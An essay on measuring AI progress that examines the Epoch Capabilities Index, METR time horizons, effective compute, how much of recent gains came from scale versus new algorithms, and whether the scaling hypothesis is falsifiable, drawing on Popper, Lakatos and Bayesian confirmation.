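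In an August 2026 essay on how people measure AI progress, Gregory Lewis points out that the size of a unit depends on the choice of $\sigma$. Other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but give different gaps between models. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall picture would look much the same.

He worries more that people design benchmarks to suit the models of the day. If progress slowed down while researchers wrote new tests that picked up finer and finer differences, the index could keep rising at its old rate. The slopes $\alpha_b$ are supposed to correct for this, but they do so only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which is doubtful. Lewis suspects that such an effect produced some of the apparent speed-up in ECI in 2024, when reasoning models and new tests of reasoning arrived together.

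### How a time horizon works

METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$:

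$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Suppose $h$ is 4 hours, the logarithms are to base 2, and $\alpha$ is 1. The agent then has a 73% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task and a 27% chance at an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is only about an hour and a half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and that agents usually finish much faster. It also cautions that a 50% success rate at the horizon doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

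The horizon depends a lot on how long METR records people taking on the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about these times. If the people METR timed were systematically too fast or too slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the horizons alike doesn't change how fast they grow. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

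### Speeding up and hitting a wall

ECI over time looks like a fairly straight line, and the time horizon shoots upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Imagine four models released six months apart, with the same success curve as in the example above:

| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since A | Success on half-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
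| A | 1 hour | 0 | 73% |
| B | 2 hours | 1 | 88% |
| C | 4 hours | 2 | 95% |
| D | 8 hours | 3 | 98% |

Three different descriptions of progress across these four models are all correct. Measured in hours, the gains from each model to the next are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. Measured in doublings, it is steady. On the test of half-hour tasks, the gains are 15, 7 and 3 points, so someone could report that AI progress is stalling.

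To choose between them, people would need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of ability, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark measures how well a model answers certain questions, but people care about something broader, such as whether it is good at mathematics. Testing experts call the match between the two construct validity. A loose match is enough to show which of two models is probably better, but showing how much better takes a far closer one. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4.

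The time horizon is measured in real hours, but equal increases in hours may not be equal increases in ability. METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, ability would have risen more between these two versions than it had from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks the time people need probably grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce an exponential rise in the horizon. He accepts that someone could reject this and treat the hours as the real measure. There is no better reason to treat loss as the real measure, which weakens any argument that scaling is nearly useless because loss falls so slowly.

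Lewis seems right about this, and his argument leaves much less to debate about whether AI progress "is exponential". It doesn't affect questions that have their own units, such as whether a model can do a certain job and at what cost.

It also doesn't explain away the mismatch between OpenAI's loss and ECI. If ability depended only on loss, through some smooth curve of unknown shape, then when loss suddenly began to fall seven times as fast, ability would also start rising seven times as fast, whatever units people used, unless the curve itself bent at exactly that level of loss. A margin of a few points in ECI couldn't hide a sevenfold change, so ability almost certainly depends on other things as well.

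### Tests that models have outgrown

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the best estimate for Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

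METR published its next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is much harder for models to reach the top score on such tasks, but someone has to mark them, and experts may disagree about the marks.

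Scores on other tests are also near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar puzzles. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the 99.9% came from running the model in OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available across requests. With the test's default software, the same model scored 62.7%. The score therefore measures the model and the software together, and a low score may mean only that the software was unsuitable.

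High scores can also overstate what a model does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal use. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam relied on a conversion from ECI to time horizons that METR's tasks are too short to check. But a large gap is believable, since METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

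### Succeeding every time

A model that can do a task once may still fail at it often, and its horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. On the success curve used in the examples above, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

Reliability matters most in long tasks because errors accumulate over the steps, as they do over the tokens of a 20-token answer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't notice and correct its errors, will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A 50% time horizon gives little information about this reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single faulty task could distort the result. It expects a 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because the trends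 for those two are very similar.

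## Separating the effect of scale from the effect of new methods

The attribution claim is that most past progress came from scale. Comparing two finished models can't test this, because they differ in too many ways. When a 2026 model finishes a long task that no 2023 model could, its developers may have used more compute, but they also chose different text, changed the architecture, added reinforcement learning and gave the model tools. If every company that doubled its compute also switched to better data, the models with more compute would be better even if the extra compute had no effect.

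Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* that released models "confound architecture with data, recipe, and scale", so a claim about causes needs an experiment that deliberately changes one thing. They did this with very small networks. One network kept a summary of everything it had read in a memory of 64 numbers, and its error rate at recalling an exact item was 99.4%. When they added a single layer that could look back over the whole text, the error fell to zero. The change in architecture made the difference, but they point out that the new layer also needs more memory, so the two networks also differed somewhat in size.

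### Effective compute

Researchers often express a better algorithm as an equivalent amount of compute. Effective compute is the amount an older recipe would have needed to get the same result:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C$$

Here $C$ is the compute the developer actually used, and $A$ is how many times more efficient the new recipe is than the old one.

Suppose the 2024 recipe needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain loss, and the 2025 recipe needs only 2 × 10²⁴. Then $A$ is 5. If the company now trains a model on the 2025 recipe with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it has doubled its real compute, but its effective compute is 10²⁶, ten times what it was. A graph with effective compute on the horizontal axis shows a tenfold increase in scale. Because the two factors multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives about 30% to the extra compute and 70%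 to the new recipe.

This measure is sensible for forecasting the next model when the source of the improvement doesn't matter, but it can't test the attribution claim because it counts improvements from new methods as improvements from scale.

Effective compute also assumes that the old methods would eventually have reached the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Researchers could measure this because the old and new methods both reach AlexNet's accuracy. But the same paper argues that 44 may be a serious underestimate of progress, because it leaves out whatever first made an ability possible. The compute that the methods of 2012 would need to write a working program is an astronomical number that doesn't mean much.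 So effective compute is much better for measuring small improvements between similar methods than for measuring the big changes that people most want to explain.

### How much came from algorithms

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. It also estimated that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than new methods did, so the attribution claim looked right for those years.

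More recent evidence favours algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in a post that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took far fewer (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

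Outside estimates put GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so even a model at Kaplan's limit would have used only five times as much compute as GPT-4. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency compounds to a factor of 216 over three years. On those figures, algorithms would account for about 77% of the improvement.

But the answer depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If a company multiplies its training compute by four every year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, compute accounts for 56% of the progress and the attribution claim is true. If the algorithms become six times as efficient each year, compute's share falls to 44% and the claim is false.

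Nobody observes $A$ directly. Researchers usually estimate how much a model's capability has grown, divide by the growth in compute, and attribute the remainder to algorithmic progress. An error in the compute estimate therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and outsiders who overestimate a new model's compute threefold will underestimate its efficiency threefold. A minor case had already occurred with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) quotes a correction by the researcher Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had contacted to say that it was not a 10²⁶ model.

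Kaplan knows the real figures for Claude, so his statement deserves more weight than an outsider's estimate. But it covers only one company and a few years, and compute may have mattered more before 2023. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. If a company runs a thousand trial models to find a method that lets it train a model with a fifth of the compute, the saving counts as algorithmic progress, but nobody would have found the method without the compute for those trials.

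### Algorithms that need scale

Multiplying $A$ by $C$ makes sense only if a new method helps equally at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important methods don't. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models one at a time, and used estimates from other research for the rest. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain.

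Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which researchers began to do around 2017. LSTMs are networks that read text one word after another, and transformers are the architecture behind today's language models. In experiments at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating that advantage to large models raised the total gain to nearly 7,000-fold. Frontier developers therefore gained far more from new algorithms than people training small models did. For small models, new algorithms helped only about as much as better hardware.

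The 2024 study tested for this effect and found almost none. It allowed the exponents of its scaling law to change over time, and they barely changed. Gundlach and colleagues probably have the better evidence, because they trained the old and new architectures side by side, whereas the earlier study fitted a formula to published models that differed in many ways at once.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of an algorithm that depends on scale. If $K$ is capability, it supposes that

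$$K = \min(A, C) \times C$$

so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

| Algorithm quality, A | Compute, C | Capability, K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

In this example, the better algorithm alone gives no gain, the extra compute alone gives a tenfold gain, and the two together give a hundredfold gain. Removing the algorithm would therefore eliminate 90% of the final capability, and removing the compute would eliminate 99%. Because these shares add up to 189%, there is no single answer to how much of the gain was due to scale.

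Gundlach and colleagues suggest why so many algorithms favour large models. Companies were scaling up anyway, so researchers may have looked for methods that could use the compute. If chips had stopped improving in 2015, researchers might have found methods that suit small models instead. We therefore can't infer from the small gains in Gundlach's experiments what researchers could have achieved without scaling. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that favours large models may look unimpressive in a small trial, so that a company has to pay for a large run to recognise its value.

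How much this distorts an estimate depends on the period it covers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows why with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company also trains a model on the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, then the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed scale.

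Davidson thinks the distortion is small because he guesses that companies compare their recipes every few months, when compute has grown little. That is plausible for a company's own estimates. But the attribution claim covers a decade or more in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and over that period the part of the gain that needed both scale and new methods may be the largest.

### The change of slope in 2024

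The best-known sign that a new method mattered is the faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The top score among non-reasoning models rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 137.6 (GPT-4.5, February 2025). The top score among reasoning models rose from 136.6 to 162.5 in the 21 months to June 2026.

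The extra 8 points a year can't safely be credited to reasoning alone. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also by Epoch AI, warns that several things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and they used more compute to answer each question. At least some of these changes are increases in scale. The 6 points a year is also a poor guide to what would have happened without reasoning models, since companies had moved much of their effort elsewhere.

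New benchmarks may also have exaggerated the bend, as Gregory Lewis suspected. Epoch AI looked at WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on problems of this kind. If so, the acceleration was real but covered a narrower range of tasks than ECI implies.

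The speedup came at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the bend of 2024 was in the scores of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. Nostalgebraist suspects that the later bend came because large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, though many people credit it to AI agents that help with research. If the bend came only from the choice of benchmarks, it should have appeared in both companies' models at about the same time. The gap of about a year makes that explanation less likely, but it can't show how much of the speedup came from the method and how much from the compute each company put into it.

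Comparisons between models with similar pretraining are more informative. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a larger gap between GPT-4o, which scored 127, and o3, which scored 149, though their losses were also roughly equal. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The test conditions weren't identical, but that can't easily explain a 22-point gap.

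The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base network of its V3 model, so both models had exactly the same starting point. V3 scores 133.1 on ECI and R1 scores 139.7, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the old rate. DeepSeek put the cost of the further training at $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost of V3. A bigger pretraining run can't be the cause of the gain. But R1 writes much longer answers, so some of its advantage comes from using more compute on each question.

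### What reinforcement learning and longer answers cost

In October 2025, Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts of its reasoning models' scores on a mathematics contest to work out how much compute these newer gains require. Letting a model use 100 times as much compute on its answers raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Getting the same improvement from more reinforcement learning would have taken about 10,000 times the training compute.

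At first, companies could greatly increase reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute, because they were using so little of it. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold then raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

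Ord estimated very roughly that a jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000 times the compute per answer or a million times the compute for reinforcement learning. He concluded that the gains reinforcement learning could produce with little compute were nearly over, and that companies would have to rely mostly on longer answers, which they pay for every time somebody uses the model. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly suggests that progress on METR's measurements may have sped up while reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining, and that if progress stops speeding up, the episode will have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

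Progress didn't slow in the months after Ord wrote. The best ECI score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year. This doesn't show that his arithmetic was wrong, because his curves describe how much more compute improves results with a given method, and a better method moves the curve. OpenAI's pretraining also improved quickly again in 2026, and gw thinks that larger training runs were part of the reason. If Ord was right about how much compute it takes to scale reinforcement learning, the continued progress is a reason to give more of the credit to new methods and renewed pretraining.

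People also disagree about how much of the recent progress came from longer answers. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes the view in its title. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running an agent on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks it can complete. If it does, companies are paying more and more for each hour of human work that a model can replace.

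### Which of these gains count as scaling

Giving an existing method ten times as much compute is scaling, whether the method is pretraining or reinforcement learning, but finding a new method that can turn extra compute into ability is not. By this rule, OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to its first reasoning model, o1, came mostly from a new method. The step from o1 to o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning, came mostly from scaling.

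Longer answers are harder to classify. A finished model that writes 30 times as much uses more compute, so in one sense OpenAI scaled it up. But the network learns nothing from writing more, and Branwen's argument in 2020 was about what a larger network would learn. The model also learned to make good use of long answers through reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that most of the early reasoning models' improvement came from longer answers and a smaller part from better answers of the same length. Without the training, though, the extra length would have been worth much less. As with the transformer, the new method and the added compute each increased the other's effect.

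If all of this counts as scaling, the attribution claim becomes almost impossible to refute, because nearly every successful method in modern AI uses a lot of compute.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

To separate scale from method, a developer would have to train models that nobody would want to sell, including an old recipe with new amounts of compute and a new recipe with old amounts. The scores in this grid are invented:

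| | 10²³ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 recipe | 100 | 118 |
| 2026 recipe | 104 | 140 |

The public sees only the models in the top left and bottom right, which differ by 40 points. The other two models show that scale alone adds 18 points and the new recipe alone adds 4. The remaining 18 points appear only when the developer changes both. A defender of the attribution claim could attribute those 18 points to scale and an opponent could attribute them to the recipe, but they would agree on the measured scores.

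The developer would have to tune the training settings separately for each model, since untuned settings were part of the reason Kaplan's team reached a mistaken conclusion in 2020. It would also have to give every model the same tests, tools and limit on answer length. Separating the effects of compute, data, architecture and later training from one another would take 16 models, even with only two versions of each.

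Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, and trained different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not fairly comparable between models trained on different text. At the largest size, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two hardly affected each other, and adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

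If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. That is well below the threefold and sixfold estimates for larger models, as Gundlach's results suggest it should be. But 10¹⁹ operations is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and the balance may differ at the frontier. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters more for small models, which have little room for useless text. Larger models may do better with more text of lower average quality.

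They also doubt that new architectures and training methods mainly improved efficiency. Much of that research made large runs possible, by keeping the numbers inside a network from growing out of control or by fitting the calculation into the chips' memory. A 2020 recipe might break down at 10²⁶ operations. Engineers would then have to repair it to fill in the top right of the grid, and decide how many repairs they could make before it stopped being the 2020 recipe.

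The bottom-left cell is much easier to fill. Davidson asks companies to publish results from training runs that use their newest recipe and the previous year's compute. Anthropic told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so a leading company could afford such a run even at close to full size.

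## What would confirm or refute each claim

A company could settle much of the attribution question by training a few models only for research. It is less clear whether any experiment could settle the ability claim, which matters more to most people.

### Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the hypothesis has two versions and that neither is both testable and important. Their "weak" version is the loss claim. Their "strong" version is a form of the ability claim, on which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. (Branwen and Skalse use the same two words for other things.)

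They consider the weak version easy to falsify, because loss either follows a power law or doesn't, and they give a range of 0.1 to 0.35 for the exponent. Taken literally, this version was already false when they wrote, since Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.050 for compute. The range seems to come from earlier work by Hestness and colleagues on dataset size. Nobody took the mismatch as a refutation of scaling, so the version people actually hold must be looser. People who hold it expect a smooth curve, measure its exponent on small models, and extend the curve from there.

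Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the loss claim uninteresting because people care about loss only as a sign of what models can do. This is a little harsh, since a company about to pay for a huge training run has good reason to care about the model's loss. But they are right that refuting the loss claim would matter much less if loss were unrelated to ability.

They argue against the strong version from the definition of an emergent ability as one that appears suddenly and unpredictably. If nobody can predict which ability will appear or when, the only claim left to test is that larger models may gain new abilities, and no result could contradict that. They call it "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". Some cognitive scientists also describe human abilities as emergent, but they start from abilities people are known to have and propose rival explanations of how simple parts produce them.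 Experiments can count against those explanations.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure cognitive abilities in machines. Psychologists trust tests of human intelligence partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. They have a reason to expect apes to understand other minds, because apes compete and cooperate with one another. There is no similar account of what a language model's abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore dismiss the IQ scores that journalists have reported for GPT-4 and Claude 3. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together across models, which is what makes an index like ECI useful. But the correlation doesn't show what the shared factor is. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that machines may be intelligent even without a valid test, just as things were hot before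 anyone had a thermometer.

Many researchers expect lower loss to bring new abilities because they think a model that predicts well must have learned something about the process that produced its data. This part of the strong version can be tested separately. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment in which a network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and this representation affected its predictions. So at least some networks learn more than which moves tend to follow which, though a game with 64 squares is much simpler than human motives or physics.

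### Abilities that people name in advance

The ability claim doesn't require new abilities to be unpredictable. Someone can believe that lower loss brings new abilities and also say which ones to expect, as Branwen did in 2022. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin have a good objection to one definition of emergence, but it leaves some versions of the claim testable.

The deeper problem is that the claim's logical form prevents any finite set of experiments from settling it. "For every large enough fall in loss, there is a new ability" contains both a "for all" and a "there is". Verifying it would mean checking every possible fall in loss. A single large enough fall that brought no new ability of any kind would refute it, but nobody can check every kind of ability.

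A claim is easier to refute if it names the abilities a model will have instead of saying only that there are some. If a developer says that a model with a loss of 0.70 will do at least 45 of 50 listed tasks, one well-run test of such a model can refute the claim. The wording of the tasks matters a lot. Khoja, for example, forecast a 40% chance of software that watches a chess game and rules on whether a player who touched a piece failed to move it. The software has to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable grounds in more than 90% of the cases that people find ambiguous. He also gave a 90% chance that AI agents would complete eight-hour software tasks at least half the time by the end of March 2027. Forecasts like these can clearly fail, although they are about dates and don't mention loss.

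Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that developers register their predictions and methods of analysis before an experiment, as many social scientists do, and score the results in several ways, so that a jump can't come from the choice of score alone.

### Popper, Duhem and Lakatos

Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory has to rule something out. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers who measured the bending in 1919 could have found a different amount. OpenAI took a similar risk when it forecast GPT-4's final loss. Pachocki risked much less with his open-ended forecast of "transformative capabilities".

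Popper held that bare "there is" statements can't be falsified, and called them metaphysical. The sufficiency claim is one if it sets no limits on recipe or scale. But Popper didn't think metaphysical ideas were worthless. The idea that matter consists of atoms guided research for centuries before anyone could test it. The open-ended sufficiency claim may have been useful in the same way, by leading companies to try larger models.

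Failed predictions are harder to interpret than Popper's account suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a hypothesis makes predictions only with the help of other assumptions, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to all our beliefs. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A$ the other assumptions and $O$ the predicted observation, then

$$(H \text{ and } A) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{not } O \Rightarrow (\text{not } H \text{ or not } A)$$

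In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where calculations had placed it. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet and even named it Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

When a model fails a test, AI researchers can blame scaling, or they can blame the prompt, the training settings or the software around the model. Sometimes the software really is the cause, as it was for GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. When a model succeeds, sceptics can say that the questions leaked into its training text or that the test was too tidy. Someone who is sure of finding such a flaw will usually find one. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, admits that he expected to find one in METR's time horizons before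 he had looked at how METR measured them. He then found that the tasks are cleaner than real work, a fair complaint that METR agrees with.

A bet from 2022 shows how hard it can be to tell why a forecast failed. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would progress slowly, and would lose if more than one of a list of milestones occurred by the end of 2025. The list ranged from mathematics benchmarks to a robot that could put away dishes without breaking any. When a model soon did far better than expected on a set of competition problems, Barnett lowered his chance of winning to about 50%. But he mostly attributed the result to the test, because he had now read the problems himself and found them easier than people had said. He moved his expected date for general AI by only a few years. Later, in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*,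 he wrote that his timelines had simply been too long. His first explanation was reasonable at the time, but it delayed his correction of those timelines.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked with Popper, proposed judging a whole series of theories instead of a single prediction. Scientists protect the central ideas of a research programme by changing the assumptions around them. Lakatos called the programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. Proposing that Neptune existed was a progressive change because astronomers then found the planet, and proposing Vulcan would have been one too if it had existed.

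By this standard, scaling has done fairly well as a programme. The Chinchilla correction implied that a small model would beat a much larger one, and it did. The turn to reinforcement learning is more mixed. Widening "scaling" to include it protected the hypothesis when larger pretraining runs disappointed. But OpenAI's first curves for reinforcement learning implied that more of it would keep improving scores, and with o3 it did.

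Sceptics of scaling have research programmes too. Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs to combine neural networks with the explicit rules of older AI systems, an approach he calls neurosymbolic AI. When language models improved by writing and running code, he counted this as support for his view, while people who believe in scaling counted the same models as support for theirs. Both sides could claim the models because neither had specified in advance which methods its view covered. Lakatos's test also sets no deadline for giving up on a programme. Neural networks looked like a degenerating programme for long stretches after 1969, and anyone who abandoned them for that reason would have missed their later success.

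### How far a prediction should move belief

Bayesian confirmation theory replaces a verdict of true or false with a degree of belief. The rule for changing it is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $P(H \mid E)$ is the probability of the hypothesis $H$ given the evidence $E$. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the probability of the hypothesis.

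Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that today's recipe can reach human level at an affordable scale (all numbers here are invented). A vague prediction would be that next year's best model will have impressive new abilities, while a specific one would be that it will complete at least 40% of a fixed set of professional projects.

| Prediction | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the prediction comes true | Belief if it fails |
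|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 98% | 90% | 42% | 12% |
| Sharp | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |

For the vague prediction, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. The prior odds of 40 to 60 become about 43.6 to 60, so belief in the hypothesis rises from 40% to only 42%. The sharp prediction has a ratio of 5 and raises belief to 77%, even though it had no more than a 50% chance of coming true if the hypothesis was right. A failure of the vague prediction would be very informative but is rare. Ten vague successes in a row would raise belief to 61% if they were independent. They rarely are, because a single good model can produce most of them.

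Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two alignment researchers, disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, and each gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one, so someone who had been evenly split between the two views should now give his at least 67%. The support is modest because he also thought the result unlikely, and anyone who had given it a 50% chance did better than both.

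The Bayesian method doesn't determine which numbers to use, and $P(E \mid \text{not } H)$ is especially hard to choose because "scaling isn't enough" covers many different views. Someone who thinks models will stop improving next year expects very different evidence from someone who thinks they will improve for a decade and still lack one crucial ability. A fair test compares two views whose holders have both said what evidence they expect.

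### Predictions with dates

Sceptics have been most clearly wrong in their predictions about particular tasks. In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought even "GPT-5000" wouldn't, because no text explains it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. This refutes his prediction about what text can teach, though he can still argue that language models understand the physical world badly. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he was "clearly and obviously wrong" between about 2018 and 2021, when he thought of language models as toys without practical use.

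François Chollet's record is harder to judge. He designed the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and he argued that larger language models wouldn't solve them. By mid-2024 he looked right, since GPT-4o solved about 5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that more compute for GPT-4 could never have produced it. His claim held up if it was about the method used to build GPT-4, but it failed within months if it was about AI companies' general approach.

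In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Artificial general intelligence didn't arrive, GPT-5 still hallucinated, agents were unreliable, and few AI companies apart from Nvidia made a profit. But most people who expect scaling to work would also have predicted that 2025 would end without general intelligence, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Marcus adds that many would agree that scaling has reached diminishing returns. Power laws have always implied diminishing returns, so this doesn't distinguish his view from that of Kaplan's team.

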